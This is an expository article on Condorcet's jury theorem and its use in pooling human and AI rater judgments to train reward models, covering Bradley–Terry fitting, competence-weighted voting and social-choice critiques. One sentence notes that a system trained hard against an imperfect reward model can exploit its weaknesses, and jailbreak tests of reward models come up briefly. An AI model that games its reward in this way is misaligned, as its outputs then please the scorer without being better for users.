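# Jury theorems and the pooling of judgments from raters of unequal and correlated competence

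## Condorcet's jury theorem and how human ratings train a reward model

Jury theorems are mathematical results that relate the chance that a group's vote is right to the number of voters, how often each voter is right, and how far the voters' errors coincide. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest in 1785 in an essay on the probability of majority decisions. It was then almost forgotten until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Economists, political scientists, philosophers and computer scientists have since taken it up, many of them to debate whether large electorates decide well.

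AI developers face a version of the same problem when they teach a language model which answers are good. They ask raters, who may be people or other language models, to compare the model's outputs. Raters make mistakes, so developers rely on their combined judgments being better than their individual ones. Condorcet's theorem is the simplest account of when that happens.

### The theorem

Suppose n people vote on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and the majority wins, with n odd so that there are no ties. A voter's competence, p, is the probability that the voter picks the correct answer on questions of a stated kind. The same voter can have a different p for each kind of question, since someone who is good at spotting faults in computer code may be poor at judging medical advice.

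The theorem assumes that all voters have the same competence, which is above one half, and that their errors are independent, so knowing that one voter is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. If both premises hold, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 as the group grows. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call these conclusions growing reliability and infallibility.

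Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 3 × 0.144 = 0.648. Multiplying the probabilities this way requires the voters to be independent, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) points out in a similar example. By the same reasoning, if n is odd and each voter is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

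| Competence p | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.247 | about 0.02 |
| 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.527 | about 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.753 | about 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.988 | above 0.999 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the convergence as fast even for voters who are only slightly competent. That is fair for an electorate of millions, but much less true for the three to five raters who might judge one AI output. At p = 0.6, the majority of a five-rater panel is correct with a probability of only 0.683. Reaching 0.98 would take roughly ten thousand voters at p = 0.51, but only nine at p = 0.8. For small panels, better raters can therefore improve accuracy far more than additional ones.

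### Why it holds, and when it reverses

Infallibility follows from the law of large numbers, the result that the average of many independent trials settles near its expected value. Under the premises, each vote is like a toss of the same biased coin, which lands on "correct" with probability p. As n grows, the share of correct votes approaches p. Since p is above one half, the probability that a majority votes correctly tends to 1.

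The spread of that share around p, which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), explains the speed. With p = 0.6 and 11 voters, the standard deviation is about 0.15, so a share of one half is less than one standard deviation below the expected 0.6 and could easily occur by chance. With 101 voters, it is about 0.05, so a share of one half is about two standard deviations below 0.6.

Growing reliability needs a separate argument, because a probability can tend to 1 without rising at every step. Add two voters to a group of n = 2m + 1. They can change the result only if the existing margin is a single vote and both newcomers vote against the side that is ahead. Sometimes they rescue a group that was wrong by one vote, and sometimes they spoil one that was right by one vote. The first probability minus the second comes to

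C(2m + 1, m) × (p(1 − p))ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1).

The gain is positive whenever p is above one half and below 1. For a single voter with p = 0.6, m is 0 and the gain is 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which is the step from 0.600 to 0.648.

If p is below one half, the last factor is negative, so each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Its chance of being right tends to 0 as the jury grows, and the best jury has one member, as Weisstein also notes in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. Each entry in the top row of the table is 1 minus the corresponding entry in the row for 0.60.

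A rater probably wouldn't do worse than a coin toss across all tasks, but could easily do so on some kinds of task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. When comparing a confident wrong answer with a hesitant correct one, such raters could be wrong more often than right. In that case, adding more of them would make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention that, in theory, a voter who learned of this incompetence could reverse every judgment. The voter would first have to discover it, though, and know which questions it affects.

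### From comparisons to a trained AI system

Reward learning turns raters' judgments into a training signal. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. They usually apply it to a language model that can already follow instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that RLHF relies on comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier, for both people and AI models, than producing a good one.

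To train a reward model, a developer first has one or two models write two outputs for the same prompt and asks a rater which is better. The rater may have more than two choices. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues offered six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and an option to reject both. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard the strength of a preference before training and keep only which output won.

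Next the developer either pools several answers to the same comparison or uses a single one. Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent ratings for each pair, kept the three that agreed most with one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped pairs on which even those three ratings disagreed widely, and they left ties out of the reward model's training. This differs slightly from Condorcet's majority vote because a lone dissenter's rating may be dropped before the count. The finished dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. This strong agreement does not show that the raters are right.

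Accounts of the usual practice differ. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) presents majority voting or rank aggregation as the standard step before training. *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly keeps one of the four ratings for each pair in its dataset to "simulate typical RLHF data collection". The difference matters here because a developer who collects one rating per comparison cannot take a majority vote on that comparison.

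The ratings then serve to fit a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. Developers commonly make one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that produces this number. The link between scores and ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

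P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of about 0.41 gives 0.6, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores does not change it. Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities over all comparisons in the dataset.

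This procedure assumes two of Condorcet's premises without testing them. Under the formula, a rater always has a better than even chance of choosing the output with the higher score, so if the score stands for quality, every rater is competent. Summing the logarithms also treats the ratings as independent, given the scores. If most raters prefer the worse output, the fit will tend to give that output the higher score.

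Finally the developer trains the AI system against the reward model. The system writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the usual objective as the expected score minus a penalty,

E[r(x, y)] − τ × KL(trained system ‖ starting system),

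where x is a prompt and y an output. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from where it began, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a system under strong pressure to score well can exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, trains the system on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry formula, so it inherits the same assumptions about raters.

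### Where the jury is

The closest match to Condorcet's setting is a group of raters who all judge the same comparison. Wang and colleagues provide one example, and MultiPref, the dataset used in *ResponseRank*, is another. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of outputs, each with four ratings, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. With data like this, one can find the majority judgment on each item and check how often it is right.

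In other datasets, the raters judge different items. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes open datasets in which each rater judges a separate set of outputs, and one in which most comparisons have a single rater. There is no vote on any one item, but fitting the reward model still pools the judgments, because ratings of similar outputs affect the same parameters. If 100 raters did judge one pair and 60 chose A, the score gap that best fit that pair alone would be log(60/40), or about 0.41. Fitting the model in effect counts votes, and in a real dataset it counts them across similar outputs.

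In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic explicitly counted on this kind of pooling. They did little filtering of their raters, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with more intensive checks (quoted in Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*).

A panel can also consist of language models acting as raters. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, at least five different language models compared each pair of outputs. Such panels are cheap and free of fatigue, but they may be a poor fit for a jury theorem. As a rule of thumb, according to Lambert, human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data have low noise and high bias. Voting reduces noise because independent errors tend to cancel, but it does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares.

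### The premises that real rating breaks

Equal competence is the easiest premise to doubt. MultiPref mixes specialists with crowdworkers by design, and even one rater's competence varies from task to task. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard reward model still treats all raters as following the same preference mechanism. Some researchers add a reliability parameter β for each rater. This parameter multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, so raters with a larger β make choices that follow the scores more closely.

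When raters differ in competence, adding more of them can make the majority less reliable. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of the three is right with probability 0.792, so the developer would do better to ask the best rater alone or give that rater's vote more weight. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an extreme case in which each new voter is so much less competent than the last that the majority's reliability falls towards one half.

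Raters who never speak to one another can still fail to be independent, because the same instructions, misleading details in an output, and habits of thought can lead them to the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models had an average error correlation of 0.39, which gave it the statistical weight of about 2.2 independent votes. The more realistic of the later jury theorems allow for such common causes. They still find that larger groups are more reliable, but not that a group's accuracy approaches certainty as it grows.

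Condorcet's statement of the theorem implicitly assumes that raters vote sincerely, meaning that each votes for the option they believe correct on their own evidence. The theorem concerns the votes people cast, so insincere votes can lower p or correlate the raters' errors. Paid raters may have a reason to vote insincerely. Coyne reports that when OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it leaned against candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A candidate who knew of such a rule would have a motive to guess the researchers' answer. Even voters who all want the correct result can sometimes have strategic reasons to vote against their own evidence.

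Applying a jury theorem to preference data assumes that one of the two outputs really is better. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems, and it is often doubtful for preference data. Lambert observes that the chosen output need not be correct in any absolute sense, since both may be wrong and one only less so. This is not a problem, because "which of these is less wrong?" can still have a correct answer. The assumption is harder to defend when two reasonable raters disagree and neither has made a mistake. Competence is then undefined, and a larger majority shows only that more raters liked the output. Whether that counts against the method depends on whether the raters are there to stand in for the developer, give evidence about some fact, or decide the matter on the public's behalf.

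## Which rating tasks have a correct answer

Jury theorems assume a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this answer must be the same whoever sits on the panel and however the votes are counted. If an output is better only because the panel chose it, the panel cannot be wrong, and adding raters cannot make it more reliable.

A standard that a society has constructed for itself can meet this condition, as long as it existed before the vote, so the condition does not require moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. It is less clear that judgments of taste meet it, since they may only express what a person likes. Other questions lack a single answer only because they are ambiguous. "Which response is more helpful?" could mean the one the user would enjoy more or the one that would do the user more good. Two raters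 who read it differently can disagree without either being mistaken, but the developer can fix that by rewriting the question.

### What the raters are there to do

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. Competence means something different in each role and may have no meaning in the third.

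When raters extend the designers' judgment, they answer as the designers would if they had the time. The correct answer is the designers' answer, so a rater's competence is the probability of matching it. Weighting raters by competence is justified here because the designers could overrule any individual rating. But the weights measure only how well each rater predicts the designers, who may be wrong.

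When raters give evidence about a fact, such as whether a medicine's dosage is correct, competence has its ordinary meaning. Coyne thinks that in this case Condorcet's reasoning may justify reducing several ratings to one verdict. Coyne would also let developers give priority to raters with relevant expertise, so weighting by competence fits this role well.

Ratings can also be evidence about what a community thinks. Suppose 60% of a population would find a joke offensive, and a developer asks 11 randomly chosen members for their own reactions. Each says "offensive" with probability 0.6, so the majority of the sample matches the majority of the population with probability 0.753, as in Condorcet's theorem. But the members were not trying to match the majority, so those who weren't offended made no mistake. If the developer removed them as incompetent, the estimated share would rise from about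 60% to 100%. Competence weights make sense only if raters are asked what *other* people would think, because some raters are better at guessing that. For the same reason, Coyne recommends keeping the percentage when the target is a community's views.

Raters with authority form what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Their judgments count because the raters are a random, representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by what they decide. They can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the right answer. Competence is then undefined, and weighting raters by some substitute for it would make the panel unrepresentative and so undermine its authority. Coyne allows that weights based on group membership might be appropriate, for instance where a minority's preferences differ sharply from the majority's.

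Even when some people are better judges, there is a political argument against giving them more votes. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that citizens differ in competence but rejects rule by the most competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund argues that nobody can identify the most competent citizens beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightfully object. This argument has little force for a panel checking computer code, but more for one deciding how an AI system should handle abortion.

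| Task | What makes an answer correct | Is competence defined? | Weight by competence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this code run? | What happens when someone runs it | Yes | Yes, but running the code is better than voting |
| Is this claim true? | The facts | Yes, and it varies by subject | Yes |
| Would most people find this joke offensive? | The reactions of a stated population | For raters predicting others' reactions, but not for those reporting their own | Only for the predictions |
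| Which poem is better? | Possibly nothing | Only if the raters stand in for someone whose taste is the standard | Only in that case |

The last row is open to dispute. Someone who believes that good critics detect a quality in poems that others miss would say the question has a correct answer, just as the question about a claim's truth does. A developer who only wants an AI system to write in a house style can avoid the dispute, because on Coyne's view style is largely up to the designers. A factual question can also raise a non-factual one. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but whether a chatbot should take a stance on it or decline is, for Coyne, a matter for democratic input.

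### When a competence weight becomes a weight on opinions

Harm ratings are hard to place in this scheme because they mix facts about what could happen with views about what is acceptable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined the effect of sorting harm raters by consistency, a plausible sign of quality. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

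Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For every rater who had judged at least five prompts in a theme, the researchers divided the variance of those ratings by the variance expected from the same number drawn at random from all of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the rater has a settled view of the theme, while a ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within the theme as overall.

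The less consistent raters were also more permissive. Raters below the median ratio, the more consistent half, gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five, counting ratings above 50 as votes for "harmful". The majority label flipped for 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the consistent half instead of from all raters, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the inconsistent half. In their main text, they put the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters at 18.6% of prompts. Panels drawn from a random half would have been a useful comparison, because labels on closely divided prompts can flip by chance.

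Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters alike gives unstable, permissive judgments too much influence. That may be right, but the data contain no correct answers to check it against. The measure also works only if a person with a settled view rates the prompts in a theme similarly. If five prompts about weapons range from a history question to a request for building instructions, a rater who gives them 10, 25, 50, 80 and 95 will look less consistent than one who gives all five about 90, and will have a lower average, but may be drawing finer distinctions.

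Now suppose a developer uses consistency as a stand-in for competence. On some borderline prompt, the consistent half of the raters average 56 and the inconsistent half 43, roughly the gap in the study. With equal weights the average is 49.5, just under the threshold for "harmful". If the consistent raters count double, the average rises to 51.7 and the label changes. This happens without any new information about the prompt, because the developer's attempt at quality control has given strict raters more weight than lenient ones.

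Some of the inconsistency is certainly error. In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, someone gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Repeated items like these are better evidence of noise than variation within a theme, because the rater is judging the same thing each time. They can justify giving less weight to a careless rater, but not to a consistent rater with an unusual opinion.

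Statistical models of raters can confuse differences in values with differences in competence. Liu and colleagues note that raters may differ in values as well as in expertise and attention, but the reliability parameter β reduces these differences to one number. A careful rater who disagrees with the model's single ranking of outputs will get a low β, just as a careless one will. In PluriHarms, age, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so weighting raters by it would probably not silence a particular demographic group, though it would still favour one view of harm.

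### The case for representing disagreement

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Several researchers in the field think AI developers are too quick to treat disagreement as a defect in the data. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of this position in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They ask whether the "true" values that a correction is supposed to recover exist. If they don't, correcting the ratings could destroy information, and a developer could abuse the procedure to get rid of inconvenient opinions.

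Competence weights also violate anonymity, the democratic requirement that an outcome stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues do not rule these weights out. They mention more experienced raters as a possible reason for unequal weights and leave open which democratic norms apply to AI development. They also accept that asking a wider range of people tends to give more accurate answers on questions of truth. They therefore object to using jury reasoning on questions of value, and hardly at all to the theorems.

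One proposal is to have a panel rank the responses to each prompt and combine the rankings by a rule the developer has chosen openly. Others are to give users a response that lists several popular answers, or to build separate systems for groups that disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that methods designed for diverse preferences may still lose that diversity if they end by selecting one of several acceptable answers as the target.

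A developer who ignores this advice and just fits a reward model is still using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not included in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that when there is hidden context, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each output by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another output. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give each output any score.

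The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, each output's predicted win rate must equal its actual one, or changing its score would improve the fit:

average over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

Here b runs over all the outputs, and an output counts as beating itself half the time. The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is an increasing function of a's score, and this function is the same for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count always has a higher score.

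This agrees with majority voting when there are two outputs, but it need not when there are three. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons (five against green and two against blue), blue wins six and green two. The reward model would score red highest, although three of the five people rank blue first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrower majority behind them. Whether this is a sensible compromise or makes answers too bland depends on what the developer wants.

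None of this does much harm when disagreement is just noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every output, the fitted scores normally rank outputs by their average value to the raters. Problems arise when an output matters far more to some people than to others. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students.

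Suppose 80% of the users are in that position and lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information, while the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10. The average value of including the information is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it is better on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and the comparisons would be the same. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases using only the comparisons. A developer who measured competence by agreement with the majority would make matters worse, because every low-income student would appear to get this question wrong.

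### Rating the factual parts separately

Even so, the disagreement about Pell Grants includes factual questions with correct answers, such as whether the information is accurate and whether a student who qualifies could use it. Someone who works in student aid deserves extra weight on both. Whether to show the information to an audience that mostly has no use for it is another kind of question. Coyne's main recommendation is to divide rating tasks in this way and to choose, check and pool the raters for each part according to that part's role. Ghafouri and colleagues also advise asking about specific dimensions, because an overall verdict can depend on whichever aspect the rater happened to notice.

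Splitting a task into separate questions can improve accuracy, but not always. Suppose a response is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe, and three raters each judge either point correctly with probability 0.8, with all errors independent. If the response is acceptable, separate majority votes get both points right with probability 0.896 × 0.896, or about 0.80. If each rater instead gives one overall verdict, each verdict is right with probability 0.64, and the majority verdict is right with probability about 0.70. For a response that is accurate but unsafe, the overall vote is slightly more likely to be right, at 0.93 against 0.91, partly because raters can reject the response for the wrong reason. Separate votes would do better still if the developer could send each question to the people who know most about it.

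Siththaranjan and colleagues found that training a reward model on answers to different questions can make it worse at judging one of them. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which some comparisons concerned helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested the resulting reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick an AI system into a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response above the safe one for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, while one trained on both kinds of comparison did so for 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of 49.5%, so a developer would need both sets of ratings and a deliberate way to combine them.

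Choosing that combination is partly a value judgment, as Coyne acknowledges. Any single reward score trades helpfulness against harmlessness at some rate, even if no one chose that rate. Experts can estimate how likely a set of instructions is to hurt someone, and a developer can weight those estimates by each expert's track record. But that record doesn't give experts any special claim to decide how much risk a more helpful answer is worth.

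## Weighting votes by competence when errors are independent

Where a task has a correct answer, an expert's vote should presumably count for more than a novice's. If the developer knows every rater's competence and the errors are independent, the exact weights follow almost directly from Bayes' rule. Real panels rarely meet both conditions, but the result still shows the most that weighting can achieve and when a plain majority is good enough.

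### Simple majority among unequal raters

Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that if errors are independent and the average competence stays at a fixed level above one half, the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 as the group grows, however much its members differ. If the average is below one half, the probability tends to 0. If it is exactly one half, the outcome depends on how the members differ, and the limit can be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.61. The limit is highest when a bare majority of m raters each have a competence of 1 − 1/(2m) and everyone else has a competence of 0. The majority is then right only if all m are right, which has probability (1 − 1/(2m))ᵐ and tends to e^(−1/2), or about 0.61.

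The words "fixed level" are essential. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found the exact condition for any panel in which a reasonable share of the raters are neither almost always right nor almost always wrong. The majority's accuracy tends to 1 if and only if

(average competence − 1/2) × √n

grows without limit. It is therefore not enough that every rater beats a coin toss. Suppose a developer recruits the best raters first, so that the i-th has competence 1/2 + 1/(4√i): 0.75 for the first, 0.625 for the fourth, 0.525 for the hundredth. The expected number of correct votes then exceeds half the panel by about √n/2, but the standard deviation of that number is also about √n/2. The majority's accuracy settles near 0.84 and stays there, however many raters the developer adds.

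Panels that judge AI outputs are small, so a result for a given n is more useful. Boland proved in 1989 that the majority is more accurate than its average member whenever the average competence is above 1/2 + 1/(2n). *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Kanazawa, 1998) restates and extends this result. The threshold is 0.667 for three raters, 0.6 for five and 0.505 for 101. Below it, the majority can do worse than the average member. In an example from Owen and colleagues, three raters with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 have an average of 0.52, but their majority is right with probability only 0.48. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, proved that this cannot happen if every rater has a competence of at least 1/2.

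Kanazawa also showed that, at or above the threshold, an unequal panel is at least as accurate as an equal one with the same average competence. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, explain why this result is misleading as an argument for mixed panels. Three raters with an accuracy of 0.7 each have a majority accuracy of 0.784. Raters with accuracies of 1, 1 and 0.1 have the same average, and their majority is always right, but only because two of them are infallible and can outvote the third, who contributes nothing.

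A majority can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one, so a developer who knows which rater is best will want to compare the majority with that rater. In the earlier example of one rater at 0.9 and two at 0.6, the weaker pair overturns the best rater's right answer (probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144) four times as often as it corrects a wrong one (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036).

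Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, give a simple test for when a new pair helps. Write each rater's competence as odds, p/(1 − p), so that 0.9 becomes 9 and 0.6 becomes 1.5. Adding two raters makes the majority more accurate if the product of their odds exceeds the odds of the best existing member. In the example the product is only 2.25, far below 9. But a group whose members are all at 0.7, with odds of 2.33, gains from adding raters at 0.6 and 0.65, because 1.5 × 1.86 = 2.79. With three members at 0.7 the majority's accuracy rises from 0.784 to 0.796, although both newcomers are worse than everyone already there. (For groups of more than one the test is sufficient but not necessary, so some pairs that fail it would still help.)

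### Deriving the best weights

The same multiplication of odds gives the best possible rule. Suppose a panel has voted on outputs A and B, exactly one of which is better, and each was equally likely to be better before the vote. Suppose also that rater i's competence, pᵢ, is the same whichever output is better.

If A is better, everyone who voted for A was right and everyone who voted for B was wrong. Because errors are independent, the probability of exactly these votes is the product of pᵢ over A's supporters times the product of (1 − pᵢ) over B's supporters. If B is better, the two groups change places. By Bayes' rule, with even prior odds, the odds that A is better are the first probability divided by the second:

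When raters choose between two options, A and B, their errors are independent, and rater i has the same probability pᵢ of being right whichever option is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, the odds in favor of A after it are P(A better | votes) / P(B better | votes) = ∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over A's supporters ÷ ∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over B's supporters.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

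log odds for A = Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over A's supporters − Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over B's supporters.

A is more likely to be the better output exactly when this difference is positive. The developer should therefore give each rater the weight log(p/(1 − p)), add up the weights of the raters who voted for each output, and pick the output with the larger sum. No other rule can do better, because this one selects the output that is more likely to be better for every possible pattern of votes.

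In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) proved the result for groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) stated the same theorem, with a proof Shapley had found in 1979, and acknowledged earlier related results. Machine-learning researchers know the formula as naive Bayes.

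With natural logarithms, the weight is 0 for a rater with a competence of 0.5, 0.41 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.7, 1.39 at 0.8, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99. Any base works, because only the ratios between weights matter. (Shapley and Grofman print 0.954 for a competence of 0.9 and call it a natural logarithm, but it is a base-10 logarithm.) The weights grow much faster than competence. A rater at 0.9 is right 1.5 times as often as a rater at 0.6 but gets 5.4 times the weight, so it takes six raters at 0.6 who all agree to outvote one at 0.9.

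Each rater's weight depends only on that rater's own competence, so a developer can compute it once and use it on any panel. But the rater's influence on the result also depends on the other panelists' weights. A rater with a weight of 0.85 decides every vote on a panel of novices but never changes the result on a panel with three experts.

The derivation assumes that a rater is equally reliable whichever output is better, which is false of a rater biased towards the output shown first. Suppose such a rater is right 90% of the time when the first output is better and 60% of the time when the second is. A vote for the first output multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while a vote for the second multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the vote against the rater's bias is stronger evidence. Showing the outputs in random order and then ignoring the order gives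 the rater a single competence of 0.75. This restores the assumption but discards the difference in strength between the two votes.

### When weights change the decision

Shapley and Grofman use a panel with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Under simple majority, three correct votes are needed. Both strong raters are right with probability 0.81, and then at least one of the weaker three must be right, which has probability 0.936. Exactly one strong rater is right with probability 0.18, and then at least two of the three must be right, which has probability 0.648. Neither is right with probability 0.01, and then all three must be right, with probability 0.216. The total is

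0.81 × 0.936 + 0.18 × 0.648 + 0.01 × 0.216 = 0.877.

Giving the weaker raters equal votes makes the panel less accurate than the expert rule, which follows one of the 0.9 raters and scores 0.900. With log-odds weights, the two strong raters have a combined weight of 4.39 and the other three only 1.22, so the strong raters decide the outcome whenever they agree. When they disagree, their weights cancel and the majority of the other three decides. Using the weaker raters only as a tie-break in this way raises accuracy to 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927.

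Many other weights produce the same decisions. Shapley and Grofman mention (0.33, 0.33, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11) and (0.47, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), which work equally well here because all that matters is which sets of raters can outvote the rest. The best rule therefore changes in jumps as competences change. If the two strong raters had competences of 0.93 and 0.87, their weights would be 2.59 and 1.90. When they disagreed, a two-to-one majority among the weaker raters would add a net 0.41, less than the gap of 0.69, so the 0.87 rater would win only with the support of all three.

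When three raters, all better than chance, judge each comparison, the best rule is either to follow the most accurate rater or to take a simple majority. If the top weight exceeds the sum of the other two, the best rater should decide alone. Otherwise, any two raters can outvote the third, and the rule is simple majority. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, and following the best rater gives an accuracy of 0.900, against 0.868 for simple majority. If the best rater's accuracy is 0.8 instead, that rater's weight drops to 1.39, less than the other two raters' combined 1.69, and simple majority is better, at 0.826 against 0.800. The two rules are equally accurate when the best rater's accuracy is about 0.845, where that rater's odds of being right equal the product of the other two raters' odds.

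Improving a weaker rater can change whether the best rater should decide alone. With competences of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, the best rater should decide alone. If training raises the lowest competence to 0.65, the other two should overrule the best rater when they agree with each other, because their shared judgment is now more reliable than the best rater's. The group's accuracy rises from 0.700 to 0.719.

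Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, show that the expert rule is best for a panel of any size if and only if the top weight exceeds the sum of all the others. They also show that the m best raters decide every result if the smallest weighted margin their votes can produce is larger than the combined weight of the remaining raters. Three raters at 0.9 always produce a margin of at least 2.20, so two more at 0.6, with a combined weight of 0.81, would never change the result under the best rule, and the developer could save the money spent on them.

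### How much weighting gains

The table gives the accuracy of each rule for several panels with independent errors.

| Competences | Simple majority | Expert rule | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.600 | 0.648 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.826 | 0.800 | 0.826 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.868 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.813 | 0.800 | 0.836 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.927 |
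| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.943 | 0.900 | 0.972 |
| 0.9 and six at 0.6 | 0.793 | 0.900 | 0.901 |

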